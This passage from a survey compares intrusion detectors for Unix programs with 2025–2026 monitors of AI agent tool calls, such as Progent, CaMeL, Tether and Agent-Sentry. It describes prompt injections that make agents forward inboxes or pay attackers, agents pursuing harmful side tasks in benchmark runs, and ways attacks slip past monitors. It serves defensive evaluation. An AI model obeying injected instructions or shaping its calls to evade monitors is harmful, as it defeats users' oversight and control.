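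Feng and colleagues compared VtPath with the program-location method on a file-transfer server and a web server. For the file-transfer server, they wrote scripts that imitated users uploading and downloading files, and tested the detectors on recordings of one million to several million calls. The two methods had almost the same false positive rate, and neither raised any false alarms after training on more than a million calls. This is encouraging, but scripted use is probably more repetitive than real use, an objection McHugh made to the Lincoln Laboratory data.

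Both methods detected three real attacks that gave superuser rights. The researchers also built two attacks that kept the order of system calls valid. VtPath detected both. The sequence method and the program-location method missed them and, by the researchers' analysis, so would both of Wagner and Dean's models. The researchers chose these attacks to demonstrate what the call stack adds, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would help in practice. They also say VtPath would usually miss an attack that happens entirely between two system calls.

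The extra information took little space or time to record. VtPath's profile of the file-transfer server took up about 30 kilobytes, compared with 10 for the program-location method. In *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, Gao, Reiter and Song timed a compilation of the Linux kernel with and without reading the return addresses. Reading them raised the total time from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, about 6%, although time spent inside the kernel rose by 27%. They also showed that an attacker who controls a program's memory can forge the addresses, so recording them makes mimicry harder but does not rule it out.

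### What the arguments add

Mutz and colleagues ignored the order of calls, which the sequence method relies on, and judged each call by its arguments alone. Their detector learns what is normal for each argument of each kind of call. It checks the length of text, its mix of characters, its structure (such as slashes between words in a file path), and whether a value belongs to a small set that the program always uses.

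For length, the detector stores the mean μ and the variance σ² of the texts in the training data. It then gives a text of length *l*, where *l* is greater than μ, the score

*p*(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)².

The score comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how probable such a large deviation can be, whatever the distribution. If a program's file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a name of 40 characters scores 25/(40 − 20)², or about 0.06, and one of 220 characters scores about 0.0006. Buffer overflows typically involve overlong text, and padding that text lowers the score further.

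The detector combines the results of these checks in a Bayesian network, which accounts for how they depend on one another. For instance, it gives less weight to the mix of characters when the text is short. At the setting that caught every attack, the network produced half as many false alarms as adding up the separate scores.

Mutz and colleagues tested the detector on the 1999 Lincoln Laboratory data, which contained 25 buffer-overflow attacks on four Solaris programs. It caught all 25 and raised 39 false alarms, while the sequence method missed three attacks and raised 208. Mutz and colleagues count the 39 as program runs in their results table but as system calls in the text, where they give a false positive rate of 31 per 100,000 calls, about 30 times Axelsson's limit.

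The detector did better on the research group's own mail server. After two days of training, it raised 15 false alarms in five days, or about 3 per 100,000 calls. The group reports no attacks in that time, so this test gives no detection rate. The server ran different programs from the Solaris machine, but the training data may also explain part of the improvement. Mutz and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms on the Lincoln Laboratory data to training weeks so uniform that the detector later flagged ordinary variation. McHugh had worried that artificial data would make a detector look better than it was, but here it may have made the detector look worse.

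The perfect detection rate also needs qualification. Mutz and colleagues chose what to measure after studying how known attacks affect arguments, so their detector benefited from some knowledge of attacks. They also left out policy violations, such as reading secret files that an administrator had failed to protect, because the program itself does nothing abnormal in those cases. Bowen and colleagues' hand-written specifications had caught several such violations because somebody had written the policy down. Their 80% detection rate on 30 attacks therefore can't be compared directly with Mutz and colleagues' 25 out of 25.

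Checking arguments did not noticeably slow down a busy file server. The server made only about 210 monitored calls a second, and the detector analysed only a selection of security-relevant calls. This may be why the slowdown was so much smaller than in the experiment that Forrest and colleagues describe, where including arguments made a monitor 4 to 10 times slower.

### Learning methods and data sets

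The sequence method records only whether a sequence has occurred. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared it with three alternatives to see whether a more sophisticated method would learn more from the same traces. One treats sequences as suspicious if they were rare in training, as well as if they never occurred. Another, a program called RIPPER, replaces the list of sequences with a smaller set of rules. The most powerful, a hidden Markov model, also needs far more computation. It assumes that a program moves between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state.

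Warrender and colleagues concluded that methods weaker than hidden Markov models were probably sufficient for this task. They used nine data sets from eight programs, many of them recorded in everyday use, but these allowed only a rough comparison. The largest set, from `sendmail`, had 44.5 million calls and no intrusions. Those from `login` and `ps` had many intrusions but only 12 and 24 normal traces, too few to measure false alarms properly. Most of the other programs had a single type of intrusion, which a method either catches or misses at a given threshold. The researchers therefore pooled the results across programs. Pooling also showed which methods needed separate tuning for each program.

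The comparison by Mutz and colleagues is more detailed. It covers the sequence method, a version that ignores the order of calls within the window ("bags"), two methods that look for outliers, and their own detector:

| Method | Attacks missed, of 25 | False alarms: `ps` | `ftpd` | `sendmail` | `telnetd` | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 3 | 12 | 21 | 75 | 99 | 208 |
| Bags of calls | 3 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 99 | 116 |
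| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 47 | 21 | 89 | 21 | 179 |
| Clustering | 12 | 25 | 20 | 106 | 6 | 158 |
| Arguments | 0 | 0 | 14 | 8 | 17 | 39 |

Among the four methods that use only the names of calls, false alarms depended more on the data set than on the method of learning. The methods' totals differ by less than a factor of two, but a single method could raise one false alarm on `sendmail` and 99 on `telnetd`. Some of this variation is because certain programs ran much more often than others, but that can't explain why the methods' ranking changes between programs. Clustering had the fewest false alarms of the five methods on `telnetd` and the most on `sendmail`. A test on one program is therefore a poor guide to which method will work best on another.

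The method did matter for detection in one case, since clustering missed 12 of the 14 attacks on `ps`. But the largest improvement in the table came from giving the detector different information, namely the arguments. Feng and colleagues similarly found that VtPath and their own version of the program-location method had nearly equal false-alarm rates. The original version of that method had a much higher rate because of programming errors.

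Easy attacks can also hide differences between methods. Feng and colleagues discuss a study by Wespi, Dacier and Debar in which variable-length patterns scored higher than fixed-length sequences. The fixed-length method had already reached its maximum possible score on every intrusion, so the attacks were probably too easy to show which method was better.

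## Controlled tests of monitors for agent tool calls

Each way of describing a Unix program's good behaviour has a counterpart for agents. Developers can write rules by hand, derive a specification from the user's request instead of source code, or learn a profile from recorded runs. Several groups built and tested such monitors in 2025 and 2026. Most of the monitors block calls instead of only raising alarms, so a false positive can prevent the user's task from being finished as well as take up somebody's attention.

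### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger (an event such as a planned action), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement step. One of their examples guards against payments to the wrong person:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
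end
```

The monitor runs the check when the agent is about to transfer money. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the payee is not a verified family member, the agent pauses until the user approves. A rule can also end the run, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider its plan. The rule is short because most of the logic is in `is_to_family_member`, a function that somebody has to write separately.

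Wang and colleagues tried the language on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and 25 hand-written rules flagged 333 of these (79%). In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Leaving those categories out raises the share to 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged code and let 58 of the 333 programs run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was false even though every instruction was risky.

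For a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the traffic laws every time. Checking a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average for the coding agent and the robot, whose runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results mainly show that the language can express the necessary rules. The robot benchmark is also repetitive. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of suitable objects, prevents 96 of the benchmark's hazardous cases.

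Some hand-written rules describe attacks instead of permitted behaviour. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool, unrelated to TraceAegis and AegisMCP, that intercepts each call and compares all the text in its arguments with 22 patterns typical of known attacks. The tool then applies the operator's policies and can hold a risky call until a person approves it. In the paper's test, it blocked all 48 attacks, flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

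This approach is close to misuse detection, and its perfect score has the usual limits of that method. Yuan and colleagues took the 48 attacks from published collections of techniques, and the patterns cover the same families of technique. The test shows that the patterns work on the kinds of attack they were written for, but Yuan and colleagues warn that the tool may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

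The false positive rate is also hard to apply elsewhere, because all six false alarms came from legitimate database queries that joined two conditions with "or". An agent might trigger many such alarms or none, depending on how often it queries a database. If false alarms were spread evenly over all calls, a run of 50 calls would have a 45% chance of at least one.

### Following data from one command to the next

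Rules applied to each call separately miss harm that builds up over several calls. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built *Tether*, a monitor for coding agents that tracks where sensitive data has gone. In their example, an agent may read a company's inventory and may upload a status report to an outside site, but it must not send the inventory there. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it and uploads the same file again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory. Tether gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive". When the agent copies the inventory over the report, Tether gives the report the inventory's label, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

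The text of a command doesn't show what the command will do, because one short line can start a program that does almost anything. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer of the file system and records the system calls. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and holds any network request until it has checked the actions so far against the policy. If the policy forbids one of them, Tether discards the changes. In effect, this places a system-call monitor, like those in older host intrusion detection, underneath an AI agent. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the translation conservatively counts this as data passing between them, whether or not any did.

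The policy has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that it guarantees seven properties, for example that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs cover Tether's 11 kinds of action but not whether Tether translates system calls into these actions correctly, which the researchers examined by running many randomly generated workflows.

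They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, one of system administration and one of software engineering, in which some agents had pursued a harmful side task. For comparison they gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, using the model Claude Sonnet 5:

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | LinuxArena: harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
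|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

The table covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues judge that no formal monitor could catch the harm in 28.2% of the runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second, because recognising it requires understanding the content. For instance, an agent might put malicious code into a file it has permission to edit. Many other runs used databases or background processes. Tether could stop these runs only by forbidding all use of databases or background processes, which ordinary software development also needs.

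The false positive rates may also be too favourable. The researchers revised the policy over several rounds with a language model's help, testing it on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. They did not tune auto mode this way, although its second configuration received the finished policy. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested edits to protected files, and an owner might want to know about those edits. Another 17 were for commands that opened secret files without needing them, such as a search through a whole disk.

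Sistla and colleagues cite Axelsson's argument and expect most blocks in real use to be mistaken. Over both benchmarks, Tether flagged 4.7% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were harmful and Tether caught them all, about one alarm in 47 would be real. That is much better than the one in 420 calculated earlier for the monitor of Kekatos and colleagues, but the estimate for Tether depends on its detection rate being as high on runs it cannot interpret.

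### Permissions drafted by a language model

A single policy for all tasks will fit some of them badly. An agent needs its tool for sending email to give Alice an update, but not to summarise the inbox, where an attacker could use that tool to get data out. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each request its own permissions. A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, for example allowing `send_slack_msg` only if the recipient is "alice". Rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it normally tells the agent why, so that the agent can continue the task another way.

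Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. This first version may be too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email asks. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The real need for more tools and the attacker's instruction both arrive in the results of tool calls.

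Progent lets the language model propose a new policy and compares it with the old one. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If *C*(*p*) is the set of calls that policy *p* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*C*(new) ⊆ *C*(old).

If the new policy would allow even one more call, a person or a predefined rule must approve it. An injection that fools the model still cannot widen the permissions without this approval. Progent does not protect against attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one seller's product.

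In the main tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for prompt injection, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was never updated, and none succeeded when a person reviewed that policy and every expansion of it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attackers' tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

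Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% rate with a setting that approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. That is a realistic worst case, given how readily people approve prompts. With every expansion approved, the solver's check could not have blocked anything in those runs. The low rate therefore depended on the policy-writing model, which must usually not have proposed what the attackers wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen a policy when a tool's result contains an injection, and this setting does not remove that risk. Requiring a person's approval for expansions would remove most of it and would interrupt users little, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

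Such a monitor has fewer attacks to block when the agent is better trained. With Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a monitor and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, draft permanent rules instead of rules for one request. They gave it three example rules and, for the coding agent and the robot, a tenth of the risky cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. In the driving test, where it had no example cases, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, compared with all eight for the hand-written rules. The result for the robot is unclear because Wang and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of risky cases stopped. They report this share as 95.56%, which is also their figure for precision (the share of alarms that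 were correct), but they report recall, which is by definition the same share, as 70.96%.

Some of the model's draft rules were too narrow and others were too broad. A rule to protect critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. A rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring of liquids banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Another rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. The experts who wrote specifications for Unix programs also left gaps and caused false alarms, but they could test and correct a specification before anyone relied on it. An agent needs a policy for a single request within seconds, which leaves little time for review.

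### A plan made before the agent reads untrusted data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, restricts the agent more tightly. One language model, the planner, reads the user's request but no untrusted data, and decides which tools to call and how data passes between them. A second, quarantined model processes the untrusted content but cannot change the plan, so an email can supply an amount or a date but cannot add a step. Further checks limit where each piece of data may go.

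Among monitors for agents, this is the closest equivalent to Wagner and Dean's models of Unix programs. Neither method needs training runs, and both determine the permitted calls in advance from something the attacker has not touched. With both, harm can still occur when every call follows the permitted path. For example, if the plan is to pay the bill in a file, a forged bill can supply the wrong account number unless the data checks catch it.

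A model derived from a program's code allows every correct run of the program, whereas CaMeL's planner has to predict what each new task will require. When the prediction is wrong, the agent may be unable to finish. For example, the planner cannot list the steps in Alice's to-do email before anything has read it. Incomplete plans therefore lead mainly to unfinished tasks.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of harmless runs through, and it took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for Progent. The paper also cites a 0% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. Sequeira and colleagues were presenting a competing monitor, so they had little reason to look for CaMeL's best configuration. Still, a low completion rate would be expected on AgentDyn because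 its tasks include helpful third-party instructions.

Sequeira and colleagues' comparison was less fair to Progent, because they gave it one fixed policy per agent, whereas Shi and colleagues designed it to write a policy for each request. On the same tasks, Progent allowed 93.7% of harmless runs and blocked 88.4% of attacks, but on a larger benchmark that Sequeira and colleagues had built, it allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs. They attribute this to an email address that is a proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A fixed list of allowed recipients must either include the address and let the attack through, or exclude it and break the legitimate tasks. Shi and colleagues chose per-request policies partly to avoid this problem, so the result is good evidence against fixed lists of recipients but weak evidence against Progent used as intended.

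### Profiles learned from agents' runs

*TraceAegis* learns profiles of agents that follow a routine. One of its two test agents recommends hospital departments to patients, and the other handles a car maker's purchase requests. The monitor uses normal runs to infer which tools come before others, and arranges the tools in levels. Tools on the same level may come in any order, so a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress can go to orthopaedics or psychiatry first. The monitor then cuts the runs into short units, and a language model summarises when each unit is appropriate, such as orthopaedics for knee or arm pain. The monitor raises an alarm if a new run contains an unknown unit or a known unit under the wrong conditions.

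With the model DeepSeek-V3, the monitor caught 96% of 300 abnormal runs at the clinic and 93% of 300 in purchasing. The published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged 3.3% of harmless runs at the clinic and 7.0% in purchasing. These rates depend heavily on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the monitor still caught 93% of the abnormal clinic runs, but it flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. Separately, a technology company attacked its own agent, which looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. The monitor caught 132 of the 140 runs whose path the attackers had disturbed, but the published result doesn't include false alarms.

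Sequeira and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Sentry, adds provenance to the profile by recording whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. A classifier trained on harmless and attacked runs combines this with the order of calls. If the classifier's result is inconclusive, the monitor checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, have appeared in earlier harmless runs and come from a trusted source. If that check is also inconclusive, a language model assesses whether the call fits the user's request. In the main test, only 3.1% of actions reached the language model, so the monitor added an average of 0.07 seconds per run.

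The provenance record relies on the agent's model to label the source of each value, and an injection might influence those labels. The monitor compares some of the labels with the text that the tools returned. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the dependence on the model but does not remove it.

They tested the trained classifier and a simpler version that uses combinations of hand-defined rules in its place:

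| Version | Fitted on | Tested on | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Their own benchmark | Other runs from that benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Rules | Their own benchmark | Other runs from that benchmark | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Classifier | Their own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Rules | Their own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 79.1% | 95.0% |
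| Rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | The same runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The figures in the paper's summary come from the last row, where the monitor had already seen every run in the test. The third and fourth rows are a better guide for an operator whose tasks differ from the training data. In those rows, the monitor blocked between a fifth and a third of harmless runs. Sequeira and colleagues partly blame the way AgentDojo and AgentDyn phrase their tasks. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number comes from an untrusted source, whereas users in their own benchmark usually state at least one such detail. But real users also leave out these details, so a monitor has to handle such requests.

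*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* examines which parts of a record of tool calls reveal an attack. Its main data set has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which someone had altered the arguments of tool calls, their results or both. Classifiers that received only the tools' names, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of each response did little better than guessing. They ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 64% of the time. With the text of the arguments and responses, the best classifier ranked such pairs correctly 97.5% of the time. It caught 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones.

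Unix detectors caught most buffer overflows from short sequences of call names alone, because the attackers' code made the program make unusual requests. The attacks on agents mostly kept the same sequence of tools and changed a file path or falsified an answer. Small changes were hard to detect even from the text. One text-based detector caught 37% of the 57 sessions in which only the arguments had changed. An attack that adds a step, such as an extra email, should still be visible in the sequence of calls.

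The good results with text may be partly an artefact, because all the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. A classifier could have learned to recognise GLM-4-Flash's style. The classifiers also learned from labelled attacks, so they did not simply measure departures from a normal profile. They classify a session only after it has finished, so they can help an investigation but cannot stop an attack.

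### How regular agents are

A learned profile is useful only if the same job looks much the same each time. The print program `lpr` behaved fairly consistently at any one site, but an agent can reach the same goal by different routes because its model's output varies between runs. Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs because running the agents again would have produced different traces. When they reworded a request without changing its goal, the agent looked up different things and took its arguments from different sources. They call these differences "small but real" but do not measure them.

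*TraceAegis* gives indirect evidence that short pieces of a run make a better profile than complete runs. Without the step that arranges tools in levels and cuts runs into short units, false alarms with DeepSeek-V3 rose from about 10 to about 146 in 300 harmless clinic runs. Part of the increase came from the language model, which wrote muddled conditions when it had to summarise whole runs. Still, complete runs made a poor profile even though this agent follows a set workflow and averages fewer than five calls per run. Short pieces of a run recur more reliably, which is also why Forrest and colleagues used short windows of system calls.

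Differences between tasks are a bigger obstacle. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, the metadata classifier's score rose from 64% to 90% when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data. The classifier had learned which tools belonged to which task, which was of little use on new tasks. Profiles therefore suit agents that repeat a small set of jobs. Sequeira and colleagues restrict their method to agents built for a specific use and exclude general assistants. A general assistant may get a different request every time, so there may be no normal order of calls for a monitor to learn.

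### One monitor on several benchmarks

A monitor's false positive rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. Auto mode flagged harmless runs six times as often on MonitoringBenchHonest as on LinuxArena. Agent-Sentry's classifier flagged them ten times as often on AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks as on its developers' own benchmark. The false positive rate of the best text-based classifier in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* nearly quadrupled on ATBench, a collection of shorter sessions with subtler attacks, and the classifier's detection rate fell from 93% to 64%. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between competing monitors, so headline figures from separate papers are very weak evidence of which monitor is better.

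The developers of each monitor also ran most of the tests, often on attacks that they had selected or could study beforehand. Such tests can show that a monitor fails or that it stops a particular set of attacks, but not how often it would stop an attacker who had studied it, because most of the attack texts were written without any particular monitor in mind. Shi and colleagues did adapt an attack to Progent, and report that it succeeded much less often than it would have without the monitor. Sequeira and colleagues tried three standard wordings of the injected instructions, and Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of the attacks with each. The monitor therefore does not depend on the wording, but a capable attacker would change the calls as well. Sequeira and colleagues accept that a carefully made attack could still pass if its calls resembled normal runs and seemed to serve the user's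 request.

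## Replaying recorded agent runs through a formal monitor

Most developers of agent monitors wrote their own rule language, and many also built the benchmark they tested it on. Kekatos and colleagues instead used MonPoly, a general-purpose monitor that Basin and colleagues presented in 2011, to check recordings of agents' tool calls from three published benchmarks. They ran no agents themselves and relied on the benchmarks' own labels to determine which runs counted as harmful. Replaying recorded runs lets researchers compare many rules on the same behaviour.

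### Rules in temporal logic

MonPoly's rules are formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. A temporal logic can express that something always holds or happened earlier. "First-order" means that a rule can cover every file or payee without listing them, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. The rule for destructive actions is:

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∀*a* means "for every *a*", the arrow means "only if", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Together, they mean that an agent may take a destructive action only if that action was approved beforehand. MonPoly raises an alarm whenever the agent takes a destructive action without prior approval.

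Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of this form. They require approval before an agent destroys something, switches off a protection, commits money, sends data out, or operates or configures a device. The test used a looser version of the formula, in which any earlier approval in the same run was enough, whatever it was for.

Time limits go in square brackets. This formula describes a violation of the rule that consent to export data expires after 24 hours (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

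export(*o*) ∧ ¬ ◆[0,24] consent(*o*)

If the user consents at hour 0, MonPoly accepts an export at hour 12 but raises an alarm on the same export at hour 48. If the user consents again at hour 50, MonPoly accepts an export at hour 60. Kekatos and colleagues had to write the logs for this example themselves because none of the three benchmarks records times. The example shows that the language can express such a rule, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the rule would catch.

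A per-call rule language could enforce the same policies with added code to track the history. The advantage of the logic is that each formula has a fixed meaning and existing software can check it. *Maris* (2025) had already used the same logic to enforce privacy policies inside running multi-agent systems, but according to Kekatos and colleagues it was tested on only three applications, with 20 synthetic queries each.

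### From a recording to an alarm

MonPoly cannot identify a tool called `delete_file` as destructive, so a script first translates tool calls into events by searching the tools' names for keywords. For example, "delete" and "cancel" indicate a destructive action, and "confirm" and "authorize" indicate an approval. One recording of an attack consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script drops the first two and translates the others into an approval followed by a destructive action, so MonPoly raises no alarm and misses the attack.

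Matching keywords is error-prone. The script originally treated "ack" (for "acknowledge") in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it counted `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval. This and a similar tool name accounted for 595 false approvals, each of which suppressed every later alarm in its run. The script also misclassified some read-only tools as payments or approvals. Correcting these errors raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false positive rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues disclose that they made the corrections after seeing the first results.

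The corrected script's labels exactly matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tool names. With the same formulas but three other ways of classifying the tools, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false positives from 26.0% to 43.9%. The results therefore depend considerably on how the tools are classified.

The monitoring software is a much less likely source of error. On one of the benchmarks, MonPoly raised the same 347 alarms as three other programs, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof. But all four used the same translated log, so their agreement is not evidence that the translation was right.

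### Results on three benchmarks

The AgentDojo recordings in the main test came from GPT-4o, running without any defence.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 attack chains (71.8%) | The benchmark has no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) | 44 of 270 safe records (16.3%) |

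Across the 22 models with undefended AgentDojo recordings, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false positive rates from 16.7% to 34.8%. In 52.4% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. But an alarm anywhere in a run counted as a detection, so some of these early alarms may have concerned the user's own task rather than the attack.

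The attacks in the second benchmark come from the user, or from someone with the user's access. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, used language models to build chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm. In their example, the user asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a copy exists, and finally to clear out all the compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy. The benchmark presents the earlier, synthetic conversation to the agent as history. In live tests of eight agents, an average of 91.2% of these attacks succeeded.

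The monitor could score 71.8% on STAC without recognising such combinations. In the example, the general rule would flag the last deletion because it has no recorded approval, even if the compressed files were worthless. A monitor that raised an alarm on every call would score 100% on STAC, because the benchmark has no harmless runs in which an alarm would count as false.

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) includes harmless records, but the rules barely separated them from the harmful ones. The dataset contains short records of agents at work, averaging 2.6 turns, which people labeled as safe or unsafe. Some contain prompt injections, while in others the agent makes a mistake by itself. For example, a user leaving home asks an agent to switch off the electrical devices, and it switches off the security cameras too. Many of the harms are in the content, such as private information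 or bad advice, and don't show in the type of call.

A rule written for a particular danger can do better. In another R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The five general rules missed this, but a rule requiring consent before any permanent grant of access caught it. Kekatos and colleagues wrote that rule while looking at this record, so the result is only an illustration.

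### Why the general rules flagged types of action

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o recordings from AgentDojo contains an explicit approval. The condition ◆ approved(*a*), which requires that action *a* was approved earlier, is therefore never true, and the rule for catching unapproved destructive actions raises an alarm on every destructive action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of keywords would have given the same results.

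A monitor that flags types of action works badly when the user's task and the attack involve the same type. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs (19 of 24), because people ask a banking agent to make payments. In the travel tasks, where agents seldom move money or send anything out, the rules flagged 11.1% of harmless runs but only 16.5% of successful attacks.

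The monitor also had little to flag when an agent ignored the injected instruction. It raised an alarm in 938 of the 4,749 runs where the attack failed (19.8%). This rate is lower than the rate for harmless runs, probably because the two groups contain different mixtures of tasks.

### Checking where a payee came from

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate a more precise rule with two banking runs. In both, the agent calls `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`, in that order. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the list of past transactions includes the supplier's account number, and the agent pays that account. In the attacked run, an email contains an injected instruction, and the agent pays an account number that appears only in the text of that email. A rule about transfers in general treats the two runs alike, but a rule about provenance can separate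 them:

□ ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*))

One rule allows a transfer only if the payee appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. A similar rule for office tasks allows an email only if the recipient appeared earlier in a structured field such as a list of contacts or meeting participants.

| Tasks | Rule raises an alarm on | Successful attacks with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm |
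|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any commitment of money | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | A transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office | Sending anything out | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office | An email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

Each row tests one rule, so the banking figures are lower than those for all five rules together. Checking the payee cut false alarms by almost half but lost about one in nine detections. This makes the odds that a banking alarm is real about 1.6 times as high at any base rate. That helps, but when attacks are rare, most alarms will still be false.

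The 20-point improvement in false alarms is also uncertain, because it comes from just five banking runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the payee check removed 75 alarms, an improvement of 10.7 percentage points. The median improvement for a single model was 8 points. Kekatos and colleagues report that the reduction is highly significant, but the payee check can only remove alarms, so the direction of the change was certain in advance. The size of the reduction matters more, and the 700 runs are weak evidence of it because they repeat a small set of tasks.

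This rule inevitably raises some false alarms, since people sometimes have good reason to pay someone for the first time. Kekatos and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each new payee, which would replace these alarms with prompts.

A provenance record is unreliable if outsiders can write to it, because the monitor may then accept an attacker's text as account data. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by making the monitor accept a payee as known only if the account number appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The fix stopped all the evasion they tested without changing the detection rate or the false positive rate. They say it has been shown to work only against the kind of attack they tried, and it depends on the lookups and the tools that answer them being genuine.

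The original and repaired rules gave identical results on the ordinary recordings, so an evaluation that never attacks the monitor itself would not show that the repaired rule is sound and the original is not.

### What the recordings leave out

Kekatos and colleagues counted how often the three benchmarks record the information that rules about history need:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
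|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of each event | None | None | None |
| State before and after the action | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

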